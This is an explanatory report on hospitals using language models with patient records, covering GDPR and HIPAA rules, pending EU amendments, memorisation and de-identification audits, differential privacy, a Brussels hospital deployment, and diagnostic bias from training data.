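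Fine-tuning is again the hardest use to justify. If the Belgian hospital wants to train an open-weight model on its own chest-pain notes, the care exception is a weak basis. The exception covers managing health services, which the hospital could argue includes training, but it allows only what is "necessary" for that purpose, and the hospital can treat the patients in those notes without training a model. The research exception is safer. The GDPR treats research as compatible with the purpose for which the hospital first collected the notes, and its preamble counts technological development as research. The hospital must then use anonymous notes if they would serve the project, and otherwise coded notes.

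It is less clear whether a vendor's product development also counts as research. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted guidelines on scientific research in 2026. The presidency of the Council of the EU drew on those guidelines in a note on the pending reform of the GDPR, which proposed defining research as work that is independent, contributes to the public interest, follows a systematic method and ethical standards, and allows others to verify its results. A company that keeps its training data and tests secret would struggle to meet the last condition.

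Prompts are also the easy case under the GDPR. A doctor who sends a patient's note to the tool is making a diagnosis, so the care exception applies and the hospital does not need consent. But the GDPR's duty to use no more data than necessary covers treatment, whereas HIPAA exempts some treatment disclosures from its similar limit. A Belgian hospital that sends the whole chart with each prompt should have evidence that the extra pages improve the diagnosis. It must also tell patients in its privacy notice who receives their data. Articles 13 to 15 and 22 add further rules for automated decisions.

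Unlike HIPAA, the GDPR forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, so a log that the hospital keeps to trace faults needs a deletion date. If the ranked list becomes part of the patient's file, Belgian law requires the hospital to keep it for at least 30 and at most 50 years after the last contact. Patients can ask for a copy of the log or the list, and the hospital normally has one month to answer.

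As in the United States, evaluating a system for the hospital's own purposes counts as part of managing its services, while a study with wider aims counts as research.

| Use | American hospital under HIPAA | Belgian hospital under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Health care operations, on an arguable reading, if the model serves its own patients; otherwise authorisation, a waiver, a limited data set or de-identified data | Usually the research exception, with a public-interest task or legitimate interest as the legal basis; coded notes unless anonymous ones are enough |
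| Prompts | Treatment permission; business associate agreement with the vendor | Care exception, with a public-interest task or legal obligation as the usual basis; processor contract; only the data the diagnosis needs |
| Logs | Quality improvement; no maximum period | Care or device-safety exception; deletion when the purpose ends; 30 to 50 years if part of the patient's file |
| Evaluation | Health care operations if the aim is the hospital's own care; research rules otherwise | Care exception if the aim is the hospital's own care; research exception otherwise; a contract with any outside grader |

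### The impact assessment

The Belgian hospital must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts using the records. Article 35 requires one whenever a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people, and it lists large-scale use of health data as an example. The assessment must describe the planned use and its purpose, explain why the hospital needs the data, identify the risks to patients, and set out the measures that reduce them. HIPAA's nearest equivalent, the risk analysis under the Security Rule, covers only the security of the information. The European assessment also covers harm from lawful use, such as a tool working less well for patients who speak little French or Dutch.

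For the chest-pain tool, the hospital would trace a note from the triage desk to the vendor's server and back, and record who can read it at each step. It would then consider risks such as the vendor keeping prompts for longer than agreed, the model reproducing a note from its training data, or a doctor sending home a patient with an aortic dissection because the tool ranked that diagnosis fifth. The hospital must consult its data protection officer and, where appropriate, patients or their representatives, and the vendor must help with the technical facts. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the hospital must consult the Belgian Data Protection Authority before using the tool. The authority has up to eight weeks to reply and can add six more. A new model version can alter the risks, so the hospital should review the assessment whenever the vendor replaces the model.

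### Sending notes outside the EU

HIPAA has no general rule against sending PHI abroad, but the GDPR allows transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) only under certain conditions. A transfer takes place if the vendor processes prompts on a server in Virginia or if its engineers in California can open files stored in Frankfurt.

A hospital can most simply transfer patient records outside the European Economic Area when the European Commission has decided that the destination protects personal data adequately. For the United States, such a decision covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, so the hospital must check that the vendor is on the official list. The Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020. In September 2025 the EU's General Court,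 which ranks below the Court of Justice, rejected a challenge to the current framework, and the challenger appealed.

A hospital that does not want its tool to depend on the outcome of that appeal can add the Commission's standard contractual clauses to the vendor agreement. It must then assess whether American law, especially on government surveillance, would prevent the vendor from complying with them. Running an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers avoids the problem, as long as no support company abroad can see the notes.

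### Coded notes and the Single Resolution Board case

Hospitals often replace names with codes before they share notes. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice considered whether such data is still personal data for the recipient. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced the commenters' names with codes, kept the key and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte. It had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for EU institutions, ruled that the agency had broken its duty to inform them.

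The Court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. If a recipient has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the people behind the codes, the data may not be personal for that recipient. The Court also held that the agency's duty to inform depended on whether the agency itself could identify the commenters when it collected their comments. It could, so it had to tell them that Deloitte would receive the data, even if Deloitte could not identify them. The ruling weakened the EDPB's draft guidelines of January 2025, which treated pseudonymised data as personal even when someone else held the key.

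Suppose the Belgian hospital gives coded chest-pain notes to a university team and keeps the key. The notes remain personal data for the hospital, which must have a legal basis and an exception for sharing them and must name the team, or the type of recipient, in its privacy notice. Whether they are also personal data for the university depends heavily on their text. A note about a 93-year-old former mayor with a pacemaker can identify her without the key. The team could claim to be outside the GDPR only after someone had removed such details.

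### When the model itself counts as personal data

A model can memorise passages of the notes used to train it, so the model itself may contain personal data. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to clarify this, and the Board responded with Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. Varytimidou reports in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* that the Board advised regulators to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and rejected the idea that models trained on personal data always are. A few months earlier, Hamburg's data protection regulator had argued that a language model's parameters contain no personal data.

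Under the Opinion, a model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data. One is that someone extracts their data directly from the model, for example by analysing its parameters. The other is that the model's answers reveal it, whether or not the user was looking for it. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* links the test to older guidance on anonymisation, which is based on whether someone could single out a person, link records about them or infer facts about them.

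A developer that claims its model is anonymous must be able to prove it. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient notes needs records of how it selected and cleaned the notes, which techniques it used to limit memorisation, and how the model resisted attempts to extract training text. Anonymity is harder to show if the hospital publishes the model for download, because an attacker can run far more tests on it than on a model that only the hospital's emergency doctors can query.

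The Opinion also affects hospitals that deploy models they did not train. Before deploying a model that contains personal data, a hospital should make an appropriate check that the developer complied with the GDPR in building it. datenrecht.ch, a Swiss legal site, describes this as a heavy duty of examination and documentation. If the model is truly anonymous, a breach by the developer does not make the hospital's use of it unlawful. In serious cases, a regulator can order the developer to delete the model.

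According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, the Opinion does not cover special category data, impact assessments or the reuse of data for a new purpose. The test for anonymity still applies to a model trained on health records, but the Opinion does not explain which Article 9 exception could justify the training.

### Erasing a record that has shaped a model

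Under HIPAA, a patient can ask a hospital to correct a record but has no general right to have it deleted. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their data erased, for instance when the controller no longer needs it, relied on consent that they have since withdrawn, or used it unlawfully. The right has exceptions for legal obligations, public health, and research that erasure would seriously impair.

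If a patient whose note helped to train the chest-pain tool asks the Belgian hospital to delete everything, the hospital can refuse to delete the note from the medical file, which Belgian law requires it to keep. If it trained the model with the patient's consent, it must delete the copy in the training set once the patient withdraws consent, unless another legal basis allows it to keep the copy. Training done before the withdrawal remains lawful.

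The right to erasure is difficult to apply to a model's parameters. If the model passes the anonymity test, it contains no personal data and the right does not apply. If it fails, the right may apply, and the hospital would have to retrain the model without the patient's note, show that some other technique had removed the information, or rely on an exception. One note among 100,000 slightly changes parameters throughout the model, so nobody can find and delete its contribution as they would a row in a table. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* similarly describes the right to object as largely theoretical after training.

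The hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by announcing the project, giving patients several weeks to object before training starts, and recording which notes went into each version of the model. If it retrains every year, it can leave out the notes of patients who have objected since the last training.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will create a common procedure for obtaining health records for purposes other than the patient's own care ("secondary use"). At present a developer that wants notes from ten hospitals in five countries has to negotiate with each hospital under different national rules. Under the new system it will apply for a permit from a health data access body, a public office that each member state must set up. The permitted purposes expressly include training, testing and evaluating algorithms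 for medical devices and AI systems. The regulation forbids using the data for advertising or to raise someone's insurance premiums.

The access body will normally provide anonymous data, and coded data only if the applicant shows a need for it. Permit holders will work on the records inside a secure computing environment and may not try to identify anyone. A Council of the EU draft cites that ban as an example of a legal prohibition relevant to whether people remain identifiable. Patients will be able to opt out without giving a reason, but countries may allow public bodies to override the opt-out for certain important purposes.

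Most of the rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029, and those for some kinds of data, including genetic and clinical-trial data, from March 2031. Until then the Belgian hospital has to rely on the GDPR and Belgian law. Even afterwards, permit holders may download only non-personal data from the secure environment, so a model trained there would probably have to pass the anonymity test of Opinion 28/2024 before a developer could download it.

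### The pending amendments to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. According to Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), data would not count as personal for a holder who is not reasonably likely to be able to identify anyone from it. The Commission presented this change as reflecting the Single Resolution Board ruling. A new Article 88c would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* notes that developers would still have to weigh people's interests and give them an unconditional right to object. A new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data that developers cannot feasibly remove from an AI system.

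The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, first cut the proposal back by removing its new definition of personal data. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April the member states also rejected Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By June Denmark was complaining in the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that hardly any real simplification remained for AI.

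The Council's position, adopted on 21 October 2026, restored the AI article. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, the text keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds an Article 88bis, under which a controller can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. A new Article 25a would write much of the Single Resolution Board ruling into the GDPR. Pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people concerned, but would become personal again if that party passed it to someone who can. Processors would remain under the GDPR in every case, so a vendor that hosts the hospital's coded notes could not use Article 25a to avoid its duties.

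The Council's text would let developers process health data for AI if it turned up incidentally in their training data, but not if they collected it on purpose. They would have to delete any they found or, if deletion were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This would help a company that trains a general model on web pages where some people mention their illnesses. The Belgian hospital would still need the research or care exception to fine-tune a model on chest-pain notes, because it would be choosing those notes for their health data.

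The privacy group noyb attacked the Council's position in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” for AI companies* (2026). It argues that Article 88bis would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful by default, including chats and posts from decades ago, and that the article's safeguards already apply under existing law. Max Schrems, who chairs noyb and whose lawsuits ended both earlier data agreements with the United States, called the Council's text a gift to large American companies.

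The disagreement is about whether, under Article 88bis, the balancing of interests is settled in advance or still has to be done case by case. KIberblick argues that it has to be done case by case, because balancing is part of the existing legitimate-interest basis to which the article refers. If that is right, noyb's claim that companies' interests would win automatically goes too far, although a company would certainly cite the article in its favour. noyb's objection has less force for medical records, since a developer would also need an Article 9 exception.

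The main argument for the change is legal certainty. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, argues in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) that doubt about the legal basis for training has held back AI development in Europe, and that the proposal would confirm that consent is not the only option. It also warns that other parts of the package could create new uncertainty. In a joint opinion of February 2026, summarised in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, two regulators, the EDPB and the EDPS, saw no need for the article, since developers can already rely on legitimate interest. The regulators asked for clearer rules on balancing and the right to object in case legislators kept it.

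Hospitals would notice the proposed changes to breach reporting sooner. At present, a hospital must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under the Council's text, it would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so.

None of this is law yet. EU leaders had asked for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The Council now has its negotiating position, but Parliament has yet to settle its own. Its members tabled more than 1,000 amendments, which noyb analysed in *Ranking* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected Parliament's position in February 2027. That date now looks optimistic. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported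 in *Digital Omnibus* (7 December 2026) that the talks in Parliament had paused because of a split within its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party.

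## Keeping patient records from leaking through the model

A hospital that meets every legal condition can still expose patient data, because a language model and the software around it hold that data in several places. Contracts and access rules protect some of these places, but others need technical safeguards, which can make the model less accurate.

### How patient data gets out

Identifiers that de-identification software misses stay in the training notes, and even notes without names can identify patients. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, cite hospital discharge data from Washington State that contained no names or addresses but listed the hospital, the diagnosis and the attending doctor. Researchers used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

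A model can also memorise its training text, and it is most likely to reproduce passages that appear many times. Medical records contain many such passages because doctors often copy text from one note into the next.

Patient records can leak from stored prompts and logs even if no model is trained on them. A vendor that keeps the prompts from the chest-pain tool builds up a copy of the hospital's emergency notes, which an intruder or a careless employee could expose.

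Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. To search by meaning, the software converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in these systems, points out that embeddings can reveal the text, though people often assume they hide it. The model may also answer with another patient's history if a hospital puts every patient's notes in one store and the software does not check whom a question concerns. *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (Guan, Kwok and Stiglic, 2025) reviewed 23 articles on medical uses of retrieval and found risks at every stage, from storing and transmitting the data to retrieving it and generating the answer.

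### How well software removes identifiers

Researchers judge software that removes identifiers from patient records by its recall, the share of identifiers it finds, and its precision, the share of its removals that are correct. Software with low recall leaves patients exposed, and software with low precision deletes medical content that the model needs.

In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) combined fixed rules, a model trained on clinical notes and Google's open-weight Gemma 4, all running on one workstation. Palacios and colleagues tested eight language models and several older tools on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston.

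| Notes | System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care nursing notes, 889 identifiers | Burkin's full combination | 98.9% | About 54% |
| Same | Burkin's combination without the clinical model | 96.5% | 83% |
| Same | Stanford/Penn de-identifier | 96.1% | About 64% |
| Children's cancer notes, 5,322 identifiers | DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 70% |
| Same | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88% |
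| Same | OpenMed PII | 80.1% | 69% |
| Same | Stanford TiDE | 75.9% | About 80% |

TiDE would do better in normal use, when it also has a list of each patient's known identifiers. The figures also vary with the type of note. On discharge summaries, recall fell to 95.3% for Burkin's full combination and to about 74% for the Stanford/Penn tool. Those summaries were partly artificial, because Burkin had filled the gaps left by an earlier de-identification with invented names and dates.

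Identifiers that only local people would recognise are the hardest to catch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 identifiers in the cancer notes, and 61 of them were terms such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital or the name of a building. When Palacios and colleagues described these kinds of identifier in the prompt, those misses fell to 13. Models often miss locations in other notes too. On the 1,381 varied notes in *SHIELD* (2026), the best models had an average recall of 0.90, but none exceeded 0.66 on locations.

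Human checkers miss identifiers too, so recall figures are less certain than they look. The models in the Houston study removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of these and judged them all to be real identifiers. A hospital should therefore test the software on a sample of its own notes and have someone recheck the apparent false alarms.

Suppose the American hospital wants to train a model on one million notes with five identifiers each, and its software has 99% recall. The software misses 1% of the five million identifiers, or 50,000. If the misses are independent, each note has a 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, chance of having all five identifiers removed, so about 49,000 notes still contain at least one. In practice the misses cluster, because software that fails to recognise a doctor's surname once will probably miss it again, so the 50,000 misses would affect fewer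 notes.

The number of identifiers per note matters just as much. Burkin's nursing notes contained fewer than one each on average, the Houston notes 53 and the discharge summaries 59. With 50 identifiers per note and the same 99% recall, about 395,000 of the million notes would still contain at least one identifier. Many of the missed identifiers would be dates, which reveal much less than a surname.

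### How an auditor measures memorisation

To test for memorisation, an auditor gives the model some information about a patient whose record was in the training data, has it continue the record, and compares the result with the real one. Auditors often count only matches of at least 30 consecutive tokens, because shorter ones can happen by chance.

A model can guess a patient's diagnosis correctly without having memorised the patient's record. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, give the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, for whom any good model should suggest tuberculosis. If the model suggests tuberculosis when given only the patient's high blood pressure and knee pain, it may be recalling that patient's record. An auditor can change an identifying detail, such as the patient's age,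 and see whether the suggestion disappears. The auditor can also run the same test on similar patients whose records were not used in training. If the model does equally well on both groups, it is probably relying on general medical patterns.

An auditor can test for memorisation more cleanly by adding a random label, A or B, to each patient's record before training. Nothing in the medical history predicts the label, so a model that recovers it more than half the time must have memorised something about individual patients.

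Membership inference tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information, for instance if the data came from an HIV clinic. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so an auditor scores records from inside and outside the training set and measures how well the scores separate the two. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen outside record. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

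Nemecek, Yun and colleagues ran this test on Llemr, a model fine-tuned to answer questions about patient records (*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, 2025). They compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data with 10,000 pairs from outside it and got an AUROC of 0.54. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the outside pairs, the test identified only 1.5% of the training pairs.

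### What audits of clinical models have found

The most worrying results come from Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of small American family practices. They left the identifiers in and chose only patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, such as HIV, depression or a past abortion. They then prompted the model to write a note about a patient and varied how much the prompt revealed.

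When the model was given only public facts about a patient, such as age, occupation and marital status, 4.8% of the text it generated matched the patient's real notes. When it was given details that anyone who has seen an appointment reminder might know (the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor's name and the practice location), 95.9% of the outputs contained at least one copied passage. These outputs drew on an average of 2.81 of the patient's notes.

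The model also disclosed diagnoses. When an output mentioned the condition, the AUROC for distinguishing patients who had it from those who did not was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. To check that the model was not guessing from age or sex, the researchers ran the same test on matched patients whose notes were not in the training data. The AUROC was higher for the training patients by 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV, so most of the model's ability to identify these patients came from memorised records. Only about 1% of the training patients had HIV, so having a rare diagnosis did not protect patients.

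About 36% of the copied tokens were standard phrases, such as "Negative for chest pain", which reveal little about anyone. The notes still contained names, so training on de-identified notes should leak less. The team tested the model before the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and that training might suppress some copying.

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models at Yale to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records, which is closer to what the American hospital might do. Fine-tuning improved accuracy, but the models reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information. The team also read 200 outputs by hand and found 98 further cases of potentially sensitive detail, such as family relationships. The researchers prompted the models with the beginning of a record, so an attacker would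 already need part of the patient's file.

The Yale group also found that up to 87% of the material that medical models had memorised in earlier training survived fine-tuning on a new task. A hospital therefore cannot rely on its own fine-tuning to remove text that a downloaded medical model has memorised.

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) report a much more reassuring result in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a model from scratch on coded events, such as diagnoses, drugs and test results, from 228,508 patients in MIMIC-IV, the de-identified Boston collection. Given just enough of a record to single out one patient, the model was no more likely to produce a depression diagnosis for training patients than for others. In a version trained with planted labels, the AUROC for recovering those labels was 0.549 for training patients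 and 0.500 for others. To check that the test could detect memorisation, the team deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients, and that model recovered their labels almost perfectly.

The two results probably differ because of the models and their data. Stibbe and colleagues' model had about 50 million parameters and was trained only on codes without names, while Ronaghi and colleagues' had 9 billion and was trained on free text with names and copied passages. The Yale group found that memorisation increases with model size. A hospital that fine-tunes a large model on free-text notes should expect results closer to Ronaghi and colleagues' and audit its own model before doctors use it.

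Average results can also hide the patients at greatest risk. Tonekaboni and colleagues warn that people over 85 and those with a diagnosis that appears only once in the data are easier to identify if the model leaks something. The chest-pain tool's auditor should therefore examine the outputs for these patients separately.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a trained model. In the usual method, the developer calculates how each training example would change the parameters, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the combined result. *PrivMedChat* (2026), which applies the method to medical dialogue, uses the standard definition. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results:

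Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, including a patient's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ, often 0.00001. A smaller ε means stronger protection. The factor is 2.7 when ε is 1, 7.4 when it is 2, and about 400 when it is 6. These are worst-case limits, and real attacks usually achieve far less.

Differential privacy protects one record, so the hospital must ask what the developer counted as a record. In Ronaghi and colleagues' data, patients had an average of 14 notes each. If a developer protects each note with an epsilon of 2, the epsilon for a patient with 14 notes can be as high as 28, which guarantees almost no privacy. The hospital should ask for the epsilon per patient.

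The noise also reduces accuracy. Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, trained small models to assign diagnostic codes to hospital discharge summaries. They scored each model by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The score was 0.52 without differential privacy, while the best private model scored 0.33 at an epsilon of 6 and 0.26 at an epsilon of 2. The loss was smaller for some common conditions, such as coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries), where the score fell from 0.78 to 0.67 at an epsilon of 6. Scores were generally lower for rarer codes, which is a concern for a tool that has to recognise rare conditions such as aortic dissection.

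Differential privacy made membership inference no better than guessing (an AUROC of about 0.5), but the attack had reached only 0.57 without it. In this experiment, the model therefore lost a lot of accuracy to protect against an attack that was already weak. Larger models might lose less accuracy.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that differentially private training also makes models state more falsehoods. They fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles and checked the claims in the articles it then wrote. On AI topics new to the model, 37.7% of its claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at an epsilon of 8. When the private models had failed to learn a fact, they stated a wrong one instead of leaving it out. These percentages can't be assumed to apply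 to clinical notes, but the pattern would be dangerous in a diagnostic tool.

Differential privacy makes most sense when a developer plans to publish a model or share it widely. The two hospitals could more simply use an existing model without training it on patient notes, but they would still need to protect prompts, logs and retrieval stores.

### Where to run the model

Hospitals that want to train a model together can use federated training as an alternative to a vendor's cloud or their own servers. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own notes and sends only its parameter changes to a coordinator, which combines them into a shared model.

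| Choice | What it protects | What remains exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor cloud under contract | Limits the vendor's use and retention of prompts, if the vendor keeps to the contract | Notes leave the hospital, which must trust the vendor's security | Usage fees and legal work |
| Hospital's own servers | Prompts and logs stay inside the hospital | Staff misuse and break-ins at the hospital | Hardware and skilled staff; only open-weight models |
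| Federated training | Notes stay at each hospital during training | The parameter changes and the final model can still reveal training data | Computers at every site and agreement on data formats, rules and responsibility |

Palacios and colleagues ran their models through Amazon's cloud under a business associate agreement that barred Amazon from keeping the prompts and answers or training on them. The hospital still has to rely on Amazon to honour those terms, because it cannot easily check whether Amazon does.

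A hospital's own hardware doesn't have to be expensive. Burkin's de-identification system took about 0.4 seconds per nursing note on a workstation with one graphics card, so a million short notes would take about five days. Running a large model for a whole hospital costs more. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, paid $400,000 for a server that can run the largest open-weight models, according to *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025). The hospital also uses the server for research and automated coding. The team estimates that a hospital could run a smaller model on hardware costing less than $50,000.

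Federated training lets hospitals train a shared model without pooling their notes, but the finished model can memorise text just as a centrally trained one can. Hospitals can add differential privacy, with the loss of accuracy described above. They must still decide where to run the finished model.

### The Brussels deployment

Saint-Luc's assistant, in use since 2025, is a real example of the setup the Belgian hospital might choose. It uses Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Doctors open the assistant from Epic, the hospital's electronic record system, while looking at a patient's file.

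Epic gives the assistant access only to records of the patient on the screen that the doctor may already see. The software adds the patient's age, allergies, medicines and chronic conditions to the prompt, along with up to 20 documents from the hospital file. It can add up to ten more from the Brussels health network, through which care providers share records. Each answer lists sources that the doctor can open. Because the software retrieves documents for one patient at a time, it avoids the main danger of a shared store.

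Griot and colleagues report that no patient data leaves the hospital's network. The hospital keeps its procedures and guidelines in a Microsoft cloud index, which the assistant searches by sending an embedding of the query. Doctors and the software must therefore keep patient details out of those queries. The interface shows past conversations, so the hospital also has a local log to protect.

Before launch, the hospital completed a data protection impact assessment and consulted its data protection officer. It also notified the Belgian medicines agency that the assistant was an in-house medical device, the EU legal category for devices that hospitals make for their own use.

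In a one-month pilot, 28 senior doctors from nine specialties held 482 conversations with the assistant. Eighteen used it daily and five gave up after trying it. The hospital then opened it to doctors, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it, and 561 of them used it at least once a week.

| Purpose of the conversation | Pilot | Whole hospital |
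|---|---|---|
| Finding specific information | 29.2% | 36.8% |
| Summarising records | 29.5% | 26.5% |
| Drafting notes | 15.1% | 20.7% |
| Differential diagnosis (pilot) or clinical decision support (whole hospital) | 25.1% | 11.0% |
| Other | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Staff used the assistant mostly to retrieve, summarise and draft, which together made up 84% of conversations across the hospital. "Clinical decision support" made up 11%, and diagnosis probably less, because that category presumably also covers treatment questions. The percentages are approximate because Qwen itself sorted the conversations, using only the title and first message of each.

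In one case during the pilot, a doctor asked why a patient's oxygen level had dropped, and the assistant suggested tuberculosis, which the team had not considered and then decided to rule out. Users reported only one invented fact, a statement that the team was considering palliative care, which the doctor said was true but not yet in the record. More often they complained that the assistant had left something out, such as pathology reports that it could not read.

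The hospital did not measure the assistant's diagnostic accuracy, its effect on patients or the time it saved. User feedback cannot replace these measurements, because users rated fewer than 1% of answers after the pilot, and about half of those ratings were negative. Griot and colleagues suggest that hospitals review random samples of conversations and use a second model to look for unsafe answers.

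## How training data biases diagnoses, and how to test for it

A language model learns from its training text which diagnoses go with which patients. That text also reflects who received care, what doctors believed at the time and how they wrote about the people they treated, so a model can learn errors about particular groups along with medical knowledge. A hospital that buys a finished model cannot inspect the training text, and the model's developer cannot read all of it, but both can test the model's answers. The usual test is a counterfactual audit, which changes only a patient's demographic details and checks whether the answer changes.

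### How bias gets into a model

Some groups barely appear in training text. If most descriptions of heart attacks concern men in their sixties with crushing chest pain, a model has little information for diagnosing an 88-year-old woman who arrives breathless and confused. This may be one reason accuracy fell with age in every system the EarlyDx team tested. Gaps also appear in the patients that models invent. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, asked three Chinese models to write teaching cases about hypertension, diabetes and hepatitis B. One of them, Baichuan2-turbo, never made the patient a member of an ethnic minority, although minorities make up 7.5% to 11.6% of Chinese patients with these diseases. Language is another possible gap for the Belgian hospital, because its notes are in French or Dutch and much of the medical literature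 is in English.

Medical records also reflect unequal care, which a model can learn as if it were correct. In a study of emergency patients with abdominal pain, doctors gave an opioid to 45% of the women and 56% of the men, though both groups reported similar pain. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite the study as an example of bias a model could inherit. Diagnoses have the same problem. If a doctor misdiagnosed a woman with anxiety and nobody corrected the record, training on it pushes the model toward diagnosing anxiety in similar cases. The hospital's test data contain the same kind of mistake, so testing also counts the wrong answer as correct.

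A poorly chosen training target can cause similar harm. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, describe a widely used algorithm that used patients' past costs to estimate their need for extra care. It gave Black patients too low a priority because health services had spent less on them than on equally ill White patients.

The medical literature contains claims about race that later research discredited. For example, the usual American formula for kidney function included an adjustment for Black patients until 2021. Training text mixes old and new sources, and next-token prediction has no built-in way to mark a claim as withdrawn. In 2023, researchers asked four commercial models nine questions about such claims, five times each. Young and Matthews report that every model repeated some of the false claims and that answers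 to the same question varied between runs. According to *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the models' false statements included some about lung capacity and pain thresholds. A doctor reading the answer may not catch the error. In a 2016 study that Young and Matthews cite, half of the White medical students and junior doctors questioned held false beliefs about how Black and White bodies differ, and those who did judged a Black patient to be in less pain.

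Doctors' choice of words can also carry a judgement. A note that a patient "refused" aspirin or is "non-compliant" suggests a difficult person, whereas "declined" only records a decision. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that staff copy such terms from one note into the next, so several teams may read them over the years. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) found that "refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 tokens for Black patients and 7.8 times for White patients in older notes from Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV. Stigmatising language in the prompt can also bias a model. In one audit that Young and Matthews describe, a single stigmatising sentence in a triage case could change the answer, and more such language pushed models further towards less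 active treatment.

Models also learn stereotyped links between diseases and groups. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the first diagnostic steps. They removed every mention of sex and made four models choose "male" or "female". All four labelled every cardiology case male and every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology case female. When the models could decline to choose, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini always declined, and the others declined in 58% to 84% of cases. All four still gave different lists of diagnoses for men and women when the researchers stated the patient's sex.

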